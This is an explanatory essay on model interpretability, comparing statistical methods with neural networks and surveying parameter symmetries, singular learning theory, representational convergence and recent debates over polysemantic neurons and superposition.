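Zhou and Feng built a model in which each level constructs features for the next. In their example, each level contains four forests, and each forest estimates the probability of each of three classes. The next level receives these 12 numbers along with the original columns. The procedure trains one level at a time, without gradient descent, and stops adding levels when accuracy no longer improves. *Analyzing the tree-layer structure of Deep Forests* (2020) remarks that the whole prediction is hard to interpret. Yet each of the 12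 numbers has a name, such as "the second forest's probability for class 3". The name identifies what the forest estimates, but not which conditions in the input make the estimate high.

### How the methods compare

In the table, a round of construction is a step in which the model makes new features from the columns or from features it already has.

| Method | What people choose | Rounds of construction | Order of fitting | Can people name the features? |
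|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Every column | None | All weights together | Yes, before fitting |
| Principal components, factor analysis | Weighted sums, and how many | One | Features first, regression weights afterwards | Sometimes |
| Projection pursuit | Curves of weighted sums | One | One term at a time, with readjustment | Sometimes, if few columns carry most of the weight |
| Adaptive splines | Thresholded columns and their products | A few | One term at a time, with output weights refitted together | Usually |
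| Single tree | Yes-or-no questions about columns | One per level of the tree | One split at a time, without revision | Yes, if the tree is small |
| Boosted trees | The same, plus the size and number of trees | One per level within each tree | One tree at a time | Each leaf, but not thousands together |
| Deep network | Layers, neurons and connections | One per hidden layer | All weights together | Only by studying them after training |

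Statistics and deep learning differ in degree, and no single property in the table is unique to networks. Linear regression also fits all its weights at once, a tree can have more rounds than a small network, and projection pursuit can produce features without names. A deep network is unusual because it combines many rounds, features that mix everything in the layer below, and training that changes all the features at once.

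The number of rounds and how much each new feature can mix matter most for whether a person can interpret the model. A tree can go through ten rounds and stay readable because each round adds one condition on a named column. Projection pursuit has one round, but a single feature can draw on every column. A deep network has many rounds and can mix many features in each, which compounds the difficulty. Having a large number of features also makes a model harder to interpret, as in boosting.

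A stepwise method adds features one at a time, which leaves a record of why each one is there. The third term in a projection pursuit model, for example, was added because it explained at least a tenth of the variance left by the first two. Training that adjusts every weight at once usually leaves no such record for an individual neuron. The order of fitting matters less for working out what a finished feature computes.

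Someone who can interpret a loan regression may not be able to interpret a neural network, or even a random forest, even if Wasserman and Kass are right about the discipline.

### Letting the model build only what a reader can see

Designers can also restrict construction in advance. A *generalised additive model* gives each column its own curve and adds up the results:

z = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

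Projection pursuit becomes this model if each direction is limited to a single column, and Friedman and Stuetzle note that the result is often easier to interpret. There is one graph per column. For Salih and Wang's hotel bookings, the graph would show both the rise and the fall. As in any regression, though, correlated columns can make it unclear which of them is responsible for an effect.

The neural version trains a small separate network for each column and adds their outputs. Each network may contain hundreds of unnamed neurons, but it has only one input, so a graph of its output against that input shows everything it does. People can therefore understand a model without interpreting its neurons, as long as training can't combine columns inside it.

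Because of that restriction, an additive model can't compute exclusive-or. When a column contains only 0s and 1s, its curve has just two points, so it can do no more than a straight line. Designers can add a term for a chosen pair of columns and display it as a coloured grid, but they can't display a term for five columns this way.

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that courts and hospitals should use readable models from the start. The usual alternative is to train an opaque model and then fit a second, simpler model to imitate it. The simpler model must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original perfectly, the original would be unnecessary.

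A model that imitates another can match its predictions while using different features. COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores. Their model depended on race, so they accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin points out that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so the linear model could have matched the scores even if COMPAS did not use race. This weakens the inference that COMPAS depends on race because the linear model does, though it doesn't show that COMPAS is fair.

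Complexity also leads to data-entry errors. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information. If staff mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). According to Rudin, a short list of rules predicts rearrest as well as COMPAS does. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three previous offences.

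Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, provided the data are structured and have "naturally meaningful features". On such data, she says, complicated and simple classifiers often perform about equally well.

### Many good models

Breiman thought that accuracy generally required complexity. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) argues against him using another of his own ideas, the *Rashomon effect*, which is that many different models often predict about equally well. Breiman named it after the Japanese film in which witnesses tell conflicting stories about the same event. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five of 30 columns for a regression, and many of the resulting models may have errors within 1% of the best. These models can differ completely in which columns matter. Breiman also trained a small neural network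 100 times from different random starts and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

Under the Rashomon effect, two models can disagree about individual applicants and still make about the same number of mistakes overall. This differs from the problem with duplicate columns, where different coefficients give every applicant the same score.

Breiman took the effect as a reason to distrust anyone who fits one model and claims to have found nature's mechanism. Rudin sees it as good news, because a simple model may be among the good ones. If many models are nearly as good as the best, they fill a large region in the space of possible functions. Simple functions often lie close to complicated ones, just as a smooth curve can run close to a wiggly one, so a large enough region is likely to contain a simple model. Noise in the outcome enlarges the region. It causes complicated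 models to fit chance patterns in the data, so the analyst has to restrict them, and many of the remaining candidates score about the same.

Rudin also thinks Breiman's idea of simplicity was too narrow. Breiman compared forests with linear models and with trees grown one split at a time, since the computers of the 1980s couldn't do much more. Programs can now search for a small tree that is accurate as a whole, or list all the good small trees.

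In 2001, Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO), replied to Breiman that all his models with 27 to 36 characteristics had performed the same on test data. He also reported that a readable scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman thought this was an exception, while Rudin considers it normal for noisy problems. She reports that in a project to predict manhole fires in New York, complex methods did no better than logistic regression. Power engineers could also read the regression and point out errors in the data.

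Rudin states the argument's main limit, which is that neural networks dominate in vision and language, where the right answer is usually not random once the input is known. But noise can't be the whole explanation. Consider a chest scan used to predict whether a patient will be alive in five years. The outcome is very noisy, so many models may predict it equally well. A small decision tree on the raw scan would still split on whether pixel 4,017 is brighter than 0.3, and no doctor would find that informative even if the tree predicted well. Conversely, the parity of eight labelled switches involves no noise and each input column has a clear meaning, but no additive model can compute it.

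Noise helps to explain why a simple model can be accurate, but the model also needs meaningful features. In Rudin's examples, these are the columns of the data, which people had already put a lot of work into. "Previous offences", for instance, condenses years of police and court records into one number. In her work on New York's power grid, the most accurate models were small ones whose features the team had constructed over repeated rounds of analysis. The readable models succeeded largely because people had built the features outside the model, which is much harder to do for a photograph or a page of text.

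### Asking for named features in the middle

*Concept bottleneck models* try to supply meaningful columns where the raw data have none. A network g turns the input into scores for a list of concepts that people have chosen, and a simple model predicts the outcome from those scores alone:

c = g(x),  f(x) = w · c

For knee X-rays, the concepts might be bone spurs and a narrowed joint, and the outcome might be the severity of arthritis. Specialists label each concept in the training images, and training brings the model's concept scores closer to those labels. A doctor who sees that the model has missed a bone spur can correct that score and recalculate the prediction. The labels serve the same purpose as the intermediate labels in Daniely's theorem. Somebody has to choose the right concepts and label them in many images.

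If the list leaves out something relevant, the missing information can end up in the scores anyway. Suppose severity also depends on bone density, which isn't on the list. If training adjusts both parts of the model together, it can reduce the error by scoring spurs 0.95 when the bone is dense and 0.85 when it is not. A doctor would read both scores as "spurs present", but the difference changes the predicted severity. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 removes most of this hidden information, but often makes the model less accurate.

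The network g also has its own hidden layers, whose features nobody has named. Comparing g's scores with a radiologist's labels shows how often g is right about bone spurs, but not whether it detects the spurs themselves or something that usually appears with them, such as the marks left by one hospital's X-ray machine.

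## One function, many internal arrangements

A regression on independent columns has only one best set of coefficients, but a network can have infinitely many sets of weights that give exactly the same prediction for every input. A change to the weights that leaves all predictions the same is called a *symmetry*. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues the symmetries of common network components. Three of these symmetries explain most of why a single weight can't be read like a coefficient.

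### Changing the weights without changing the predictions

The simplest symmetry is reordering. Swapping the two neurons in the exclusive-or network, along with their weights, leaves its output, h₁ − 2h₂, unchanged. A layer of 10 neurons has 10 × 9 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 possible orders, so neuron 7 in one training run has no particular connection to neuron 7 in another.

Ignoring this can invalidate a comparison. For example, suppose we average the weights of the exclusive-or network with those of its reordered copy, position by position. Both neurons become ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − ½) with an output weight of −½. The averaged network outputs 0, −½, −½ and −1½ on the four inputs, while both original networks output 0, 1, 1 and 0.

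A ReLU neuron can also be rescaled. For any c > 0, ReLU(cz) = c × ReLU(z), so multiplying the neuron's incoming weights and bias by c and dividing its outgoing weight by c doesn't change the output.

| Neuron | Output weight | Contribution at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | −2 | −2 |
| ReLU(100x₁ + 100x₂ − 100) | −0.02 | −2 |
| ReLU(0.01x₁ + 0.01x₂ − 0.01) | −200 | −2 |

Ranking neurons by the size of their output weights could put this one at the top or the bottom of the list, depending on how it is scaled. A regression coefficient also changes if the analyst measures income in thousands of dollars, but the column heading gives the unit, whereas a hidden neuron has none. Rescaling preserves the ratios between the incoming weights, so this neuron still gives x₁ and x₂ equal weight.

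The third symmetry needs a place where one matrix of weights, W, feeds directly into another, V, with no nonlinear function in between. Take any invertible matrix R, replace W with R·W, and replace V with V·R⁻¹. The two changes cancel:

(V·R⁻¹)·(R·W) = V·W

Suppose W produces the hidden values (3, −1) and V has the weights (4, 2), so the output is 4 × 3 − 2 × 1 = 10. Let R replace the two hidden values with their sum and their difference, which are 2 and 4. The matching weights are 3 and 1, so the output is still 3 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 10, even though both hidden values and both weights have changed. The factors in factor analysis can be re-expressed in the same way.

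### Where neurons become preferred coordinates

A ReLU between the two matrices removes most of this freedom. In the example, ReLU turns the hidden values (3, −1) into (3, 0), which changes the output from 10 to 12. After the change of coordinates, the hidden values are 2 and 4, which ReLU leaves unchanged, so the output is still 10 and the two networks no longer compute the same function.

Because ReLU acts on each neuron's value separately, reordering and positive rescaling still preserve the network's function, but general mixing doesn't. With tanh, another common activation function, the remaining changes are reordering and flipping the signs of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights together. The neurons are therefore a *preferred* set of coordinates for the layer. This depends on the activation function acting on each neuron separately, not just on its being nonlinear. Zhao and colleagues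 give the example of a nonlinear function that stretches or shrinks the whole activation vector according to its length, which leaves the network free to rotate its coordinates.

That neurons are preferred coordinates is a reason to examine them individually, but it doesn't guarantee that each one has a single recognisable meaning.

The attention heads of a language model have the third freedom in the standard design that Zhao and colleagues analyse. A head computes a list of numbers called a query for one token and a list called a key for another, then multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. A matching change to the keys can cancel any invertible change to the queries. A single entry of a query therefore has no meaning on its own, and anyone interpreting the head has to study the product of the query and key matrices instead.

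### Standard errors and singular models

Standard errors depend on how steeply the loss rises as a parameter moves away from its best value. A single ReLU neuron with positive input weight w, positive output weight a and positive input x outputs a·w·x, so the data can determine the product a·w but not either weight alone. If the product is 6, then w = 2 with a = 3 and w = 0.1 with a = 60 fit equally well.

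Statisticians summarise the steepness in the *Fisher information matrix* and invert it to get standard errors. With w = 2 and a = 3, the matrix is proportional to

| | w | a |
|---|---|---|
| w | 9 | 6 |
| a | 6 | 4 |

Its determinant is 9 × 4 − 6 × 6 = 0, so it has no inverse and neither weight has a standard error, although the product a·w does. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) reports that for feedforward ReLU networks the matrix has no inverse at every nontrivial setting of the weights. Adding a penalty on large weights makes it invertible, but the standard errors in directions that don't affect the predictions then reflect the penalty rather than the data.

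Tests on single weights also fail. In the example, the neuron contributes nothing if either a or w is 0, whatever the other is. On a graph of a against w, these settings form two lines that cross at zero. *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (2022) explains that the usual theory requires a single best setting at the bottom of a bowl-shaped error surface. The usual tables therefore don't give a valid p-value for a = 0.

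An analyst can still test claims about predictions, such as whether one more missed payment raises the estimated risk for a given applicant, because every equivalent arrangement gives the same predictions. The analyst can also freeze the hidden layers and treat the last layer as a regression on their activations. If the activations are linearly independent, the analyst can compute standard errors for the output weights, but these leave out all uncertainty about the features.

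Models with this problem are called singular, and Sumio Watanabe developed *singular learning theory* to describe them. Its central quantity is the *learning coefficient* λ, defined so that the volume of parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly like ε^λ as ε gets smaller. An identifiable model with d parameters has λ = d/2, and a singular one usually has a smaller λ, so 2λ serves as an effective number of parameters. The neuron above has two weights but λ = ½, so it has one effective parameter.

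This changes how statisticians should compare models. The Bayesian information criterion, a standard score, adds (d/2) log n to a model's total loss on n examples, which would rule out almost any large network. Murfet and colleagues point out that the criterion's derivation is invalid for singular models and that the correct term is λ log n. They also tested a related approximation, which treats uncertainty about the weights as a bell curve around the best fit. In their small networks, its prediction errors were at least ten times those of the other methods they tried.

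The same formula suggests that the amount of data can affect which internal solution is favoured. Suppose one solution has an average loss 0.01 higher than another, but its λ is lower by 10. With 1,000 examples, the extra loss adds 10 to the total and the lower λ subtracts about 69, so the formula favours the simpler solution. With 10,000 examples, the extra loss adds 100 and the lower λ subtracts about 92, so it favours the more accurate one. These numbers are invented. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also note that most of the theory concerns Bayesian inference, which weighs all parameter settings by their probability, rather than gradient descent.

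*The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) introduced a method for estimating λ near a trained network's weights. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) reports its use on models with up to nine billion parameters. The estimate indicates how tightly the data constrain the weights, but not what any feature responds to.

Watanabe, quoted by Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, concludes that because a parameter has no unique role in a singular model, checking the parameters can't show whether the model learned what its designer intended. This is right about individual parameters but seems too strong for the weights as a whole, which determine every prediction the network makes. An inspector can also use quantities that the symmetries don't change, such as the ratios between a neuron's incoming weights.

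### Do separately trained networks learn alike?

If separately trained networks learned the same features, an explanation of one might apply to others. Finding out whether they do takes experiments, because two training runs usually produce somewhat different functions as well as different internal arrangements, as in the Rashomon effect.

Most experiments compare representations, the lists of activations in a layer, by checking which inputs end up close together. Reordering or rotating the coordinates doesn't change how close the inputs are, but rescaling single neurons does. In the exclusive-or network, the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1) produce the activations (1, 0) and (2, 1), whose cosine similarity is 0.89 (1 would mean the same direction). Making h₂ ten times larger and its output weight ten times smaller changes the second list to (2, 10) and lowers the similarity to 0.20, but leaves every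 prediction unchanged.

Theiss and colleagues show that networks can compute exactly the same function yet have nearly uncorrelated patterns of similarity between inputs. Besides rescaling neurons, they duplicate them or add new ones whose effects on the output cancel. The range of possible patterns widens as neurons are added, up to a limit. Networks that compute different functions can also be given similar patterns. These are constructed examples, so they don't show what training tends to produce.

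*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) brought together years of evidence that training produces similar representations in different networks. In 2015, Lenc and Vedaldi joined the early layers of one image network to the later layers of another through a simple fitted layer, and the combination still worked well. Other researchers found that networks with the same architecture but different random starts often reach the same low-loss region once their neurons have been put in matching order. Some individual neurons also responded to the same patterns in several different image models.

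Huh and colleagues compared 78 image models and found that those that did well on more tasks had representations more similar to one another. They then compared image models with language models, using 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions from Wikipedia. For each pair, they listed the ten nearest pictures according to the image model and the ten nearest captions according to the language model, and measured how much the lists overlapped. The overlap was larger for better language models. They proposed that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they named after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances.

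*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that part of this trend came from how researchers measured similarity. Some similarity scores are well above zero even for unrelated random data, and they rise with the number of neurons per layer. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances to score high by luck.

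Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, recalculating the best score many times, and counting only similarity above what shuffling usually produced. The correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA, which compares the overall pattern of similarities, but stayed near 0.85 for the overlap of nearest neighbours. They conclude that models increasingly place the same inputs near each other, but they found little evidence that the models' overall geometry is similar.

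Even the agreement on neighbours depends on how many examples are available. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the comparison set from 1,024 examples to 15 million, and the overlap between the models' ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small set, the nearest match to a photograph of a car may be any other vehicle, so two models can agree without sharing much detail. With more examples available, the image model's nearest match may be a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make.

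*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that the drop is at least partly an effect of scale, because ten neighbours cover a much smaller region in a larger set. But identical representations would overlap completely in a set of any size, and the overlap between pairs of image models fell only a little in the same test. The drop is therefore good evidence that image and language models share broad categories but differ in the details.

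*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, by You, Jang and colleagues (2026), disputes the claim that agreement is only local. For each model, they linked all the examples into a single tree with the shortest total length, and found that the links also matched more closely between larger models. Agreement on distances was much weaker. When they gave less credit to shared links whose lengths differed, using a moderately strict setting, the score fell to 35% of its original value. The corresponding score for nearest neighbours fell to 39% of its original value.

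Agreement between image and language models also depends on the captions. Koepke and colleagues found that agreement stopped rising with language ability in recent models, but Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found that it kept rising when the captions were detailed and accurate. Across 21 language models, the correlation between a general knowledge test and agreement with an image model was 0.66 with such captions and 0.46 with Wikipedia captions. Agreement did not correlate significantly with mathematical ability. With good captions, image and language models reached an overlap above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. These tests used 1,024 examples, so they don't answer the objection about fine detail.

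None of these scores shows that two networks use the same features. Two image models could both place cats near other cats, one because of their ears and the other because of their fur. The shared neurons are more direct evidence, but they are only some of the neurons in the models.

### What identifiability theory can guarantee

Theorists have proved that, for some networks, the function determines the weights apart from the known symmetries. According to Zhao and colleagues, Sussmann proved in 1992 that, under certain conditions, two tanh networks that compute the same function have the same weights up to reordering neurons and flipping signs. A similar result holds for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, up to reordering and positive rescaling, if no two neurons switch on at the same boundary. Deeper ReLU networks can have further hidden symmetries.

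A rule for choosing among equivalent arrangements can also make the pattern of similarities unique. Theiss and colleagues study the arrangement with the smallest sum of squared weights. For ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) with an output weight of −2, the sum, counting the bias, is 1 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 7. Multiplying the incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing the output weight by 10 raises the sum to 300.04. A factor of about 1.07 instead of 10 gives the minimum, about 6.93. Under certain conditions, including a form of linear independence between the neurons' contributions, every arrangement that reaches the minimum has the same pattern of similarities, however many spare neurons the network has. All six of their exclusive-or solutions meet these conditions. Training with a penalty on large weights pushes a network towards such an arrangement, but the network may not reach it. The rule also doesn't choose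 between solutions that compute different functions.

For language models, a short argument gives a guarantee about the last layer. Let f(x) be the list of m activations that the model computes from the text x, and let g(y) be the list of output weights for token y. The probability of y is proportional to e^(f(x)·g(y)), so for any reference token y₀

log [p(y | x) / p(y₀ | x)] = (g(y) − g(y₀)) · f(x)

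Choose m tokens for which the differences g(y) − g(y₀) are linearly independent, and make these differences the rows of a matrix L. Then L·f(x) is a list of log probability ratios. If a second model with m activations, f′, gives exactly the same probabilities, its matrix L′ must produce the same list, so

f(x) = L⁻¹·L′·f′(x)

Because the same matrix L⁻¹·L′ works for every text, any quantity that is a weighted sum of the first model's final activations is also a weighted sum of the second's. The individual coordinates remain undetermined, and the argument doesn't cover earlier layers. It also requires the probabilities to match exactly, which they won't in two separately trained models.

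Identifying individual features requires assumptions about how the data were generated. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) observes that many methods for comparing representations or extracting concepts implicitly assume that hidden variables generated the data and that learning recovers them, up to changes such as shifts, rescalings or rotations. If the data are weighted sums of independent hidden variables, and at most one has a bell-shaped distribution, statisticians can recover the variables up to order, sign and scale. If the variables combine in more complicated ways, independence alone isn't enough. Some methods also assume that only a few of the variables are active in any one input. That assumption is plausible for photographs and text, but nobody knows the true variables, so the results can't be checked against them.

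## Whether a single neuron has a single meaning

Because neurons are a layer's preferred coordinates, the obvious way to inspect a layer is to collect the inputs that activate each neuron most strongly and look for what those inputs have in common. For many neurons, researchers could find nothing that the inputs shared. They call a neuron *polysemantic* if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things.

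In InceptionV1, the image classifier with the car circuit, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, cite it along with a neuron in their own small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a neuron in the second-to-last layer of ResNet50, another image classifier, responds strongly to both lipstick and wild boars. When such a neuron is active, its activation alone doesn't show which of these things is in the input.

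Until 2026, most interpretability researchers thought neurons normally had several meanings and looked for something other than neurons to study. Several groups have since published evidence that most neurons can be interpreted. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a neuron having one meaning.

### Five properties in two numbers

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons was *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) developed this hypothesis, using "feature" to mean a property of the input, such as "this text is in Korean", that corresponds to a direction in activation space.

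In a simple case, a network has to squeeze five properties into two numbers and then recover all five. Each property x₁ to x₅ is 1 when present and 0 when absent. The network gives each one an arrow of length 1, and the arrows d₁ to d₅ point to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72° apart. The two stored numbers are the coordinates of the sum of the arrows for the properties that are present:

h = x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + … + x₅d₅

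To recover property j, the network computes ReLU(dⱼ · h − 0.31).

The dot product of two arrows of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them. An arrow's dot product is 1 with itself, cos 72° ≈ 0.31 with each neighbour, and cos 144° ≈ −0.81 with each of the other two. If only property 1 is present, the readings for its two neighbours are 0.31 instead of 0, an error called *interference*. Subtracting 0.31 from each reading removes this error, and the ReLU sets the negative readings to 0.

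| Properties present | dⱼ · h for properties 1 to 5 | Final readings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31, 1.31, −0.50, −1.62, −0.50 | 1.00, 1.00, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.50, −0.50 | 0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0 |

The scheme works when one property occurs alone or two neighbouring properties occur together. It fails when properties 1 and 3 occur together, because the readings then indicate property 2, which is absent, and neither of the two that are present. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes the same kind of error in a two-neuron example, where "dog" and "heart" together could be mistaken for "apple".

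Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often properties occur together. If each is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more occur together in about 0.1% of inputs. Only half of the pairs cause the error, so the pentagon fails on about 0.05% of inputs. A network that used its two numbers for two of the properties and ignored the other three would miss a property in about 3% of inputs. But if each property were present half the time, two or more would occur together in 81% of inputs, and interference would be frequent. The hypothesis is therefore about *sparse* properties, which are absent from most inputs. Most things a text could mention are sparse. Larger networks also have more room, because a space with thousands of dimensions contains far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions.

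The arrangement would be bad for a reader. If d₁ points along the horizontal axis, the first stored number is

x₁ + 0.31x₂ − 0.81x₃ − 0.81x₄ + 0.31x₅

so it responds to all five properties. Rotating the pentagon would change every coefficient and work just as well, which means that the particular mixture is an accident. If neurons were like this, an inspector would learn little by asking what a neuron's inputs have in common. The inspector would first have to recover the arrows, and researchers developed sparse autoencoders to do that.

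### Mixing without superposition

A neuron can also be polysemantic without any overlapping directions. In an example from Bricken and colleagues, a model has a single neuron that is either on or off. Four situations, A to D, are equally common, and each has a different correct next token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Gradient descent would favour the second neuron, even if A and B are unrelated. Bricken and colleagues also trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, and still found neurons with several meanings.

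Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, had more success by also giving the model many neurons. Their small language model, trained on children's stories, has 8,192 neurons in each layer and keeps only the eight most active for each token. To score a neuron, they had GPT-4o-mini describe it from the texts that activated it most, then use the description to sort 20 new texts by whether they activated the neuron. GPT-4o-mini was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons from an ordinary model that predicted text equally well and 50% for guessing.

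They then trained a layer without this restriction to imitate one of the sparse layers, and found that each of its neurons mixed about 150 of the sparse layer's neurons. This is direct evidence that compression can mix features together. But this layer had to reproduce features that another network had already learned. A network trained in the ordinary way can learn broader features that fit the neurons it has, so the experiment doesn't show how much such networks mix features.

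The older view persists. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes polysemanticity in language models as widespread and offers a way to split each neuron's activations into separate meanings. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, still includes polysemanticity among its foundations.

### How many neurons a behaviour needs

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, challenged this view without interpreting individual neurons. They measured how many neurons it takes to reproduce subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with public weights. After "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has", and the score m measures how strongly it does.

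The researchers estimated each neuron's effect on the score, kept the neurons with the largest effects, and set all the others to their average activation. They calculated

faithfulness = (m of the circuit − m of nothing) / (m of the full model − m of nothing)

where "nothing" means that every neuron is set to its average. If the full model's preference is 4, the preference with nothing is 0 and the circuit's is 3.8, the faithfulness is 0.95. They also did the reverse, averaging out the circuit and keeping everything else, which should destroy the preference if the circuit is complete.

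Circuits of about 200 neurons scored close to perfect on both tests, which makes them about as small as the circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons favoured the autoencoders partly because they used a layer's outputs instead of its neurons' activations. A weight matrix has already mixed the activations together in those outputs, so features have no particular reason to line up with individual coordinates. Switching to the activations made the neuron circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method of estimating each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap with the autoencoders.

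In this test, a unit is good if it gives small circuits, whether or not anyone can understand it, so two hundred polysemantic neurons could pass. The sentences also came from four simple templates. The paper's second task gives better evidence about meaning. The model has to go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, and Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as going from the city to the state. Changing those neurons' activations changed the answer.

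### The classic cases reconsidered

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata rejected the evidence that had convinced much of the field, including himself. He works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and co-wrote the 2020 paper on the car circuit. He and his co-authors had assumed that later neurons recovered the car feature from a combination of dog neurons, but he now says that no later neuron reads that combination. In terms of the pentagon, the arrows are added together but nothing computes dⱼ · h. He also knows of no other published circuit with the shape that superposition predicts.

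Cammarata blames the rest of the confusion in InceptionV1 on weak tools for studying neurons and on the network's architecture, which made the late layers overflow. The original network had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. After ordinary architectural improvements that help deep layers learn, with the same network size and training data, he found 99–100% of the last layer's neurons easily interpretable. That layer is closest to the classifier's named categories, so its neurons may be unusually easy to name, but he describes the whole network as broadly legible.

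He then trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. This tests the hypothesis more directly, because if superposition is a response to a shortage of neurons, neurons in the smallest networks should be the most likely to combine unrelated meanings. Instead, he found that they covered broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for cars where a larger one has several for different kinds of car. *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026) summarises a related experiment in which Cammarata reduced layers to very few neurons and they still seemed interpretable.

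Cammarata thinks that most of the remaining mixtures come from what he calls *recursive generalisation*. One neuron in a language model first responded to the letters "iy", then also to "diy", and eventually to the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who had followed its training would see how each response led to the next. This makes the mixture less arbitrary than a rotated pentagon, but someone who has only the finished model still has to discover all three responses.

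His figures for language models require a closer look at their neurons. In many current models, a neuron computes two weighted sums of its inputs, a gate g and a value u, and its activation is

a = SiLU(g) × u

where SiLU is a smoothed version of ReLU. If g = 3 and u = 2, the activation is about 5.7. If g = 3 and u = −2, it is about −5.7. If g = −3, the gate is nearly closed and the activation is close to zero either way. So a neuron can be strongly active in two different ways, which Cammarata calls its *poles*.

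In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Counting poles rather than neurons raises the 90% figure, because a neuron with two unrelated jobs, one at each pole, counts as two successes. Counting this way is reasonable if later layers can use the sign to tell the two jobs apart, but it doubles the number of things to describe.

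Cammarata warns that the figure also depends on how many of a neuron's weak activations one examines and on what counts as "one thing". A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. It also seemed to have an unrelated function until he noticed that it was predicting the word "boat", which the tool had missed because it examined only earlier text. He contrasts his estimate with two results from 2023. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an OpenAI project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The models, tools and standards of success differ between these studies, so the comparison can't show how much more interpretable the neurons themselves have become. He calls his essay a working hypothesis.

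### What a neuron adds

Most of the older evidence came from asking what makes a neuron fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a project in Anthropic's fellowship programme, also ask what the neuron contributes to the model's output. In a language model, each layer adds its results to a running total for each token, the *residual stream*. A neuron always adds the same list of numbers, its output vector w, multiplied by its activation:

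contribution = a × w

The input can change the size and sign of the contribution, but not its direction.

One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for text about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it makes the model more likely to produce "John". The neuron looks polysemantic if judged only by its inputs, and an automatic description of when it fires doesn't mention "John".

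Shone and Dunlap interpret a neuron's output vector with the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, which translates the vector into tokens. The lens is built by measuring how fast the model's later activations change with those at a given layer, averaged over many token positions. They report that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model, so someone inspecting it would not need a separate translation for every layer.

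The 1% figure measures something narrower than the share of neurons that are polysemantic, since the John neuron counts as clean. It also depends on the lens, because a lens that missed one of a neuron's two concepts would make the neuron look cleaner than it is. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some token positions add enough noise to the J-lens to corrupt the average, and their improved version has to filter out spurious tokens.

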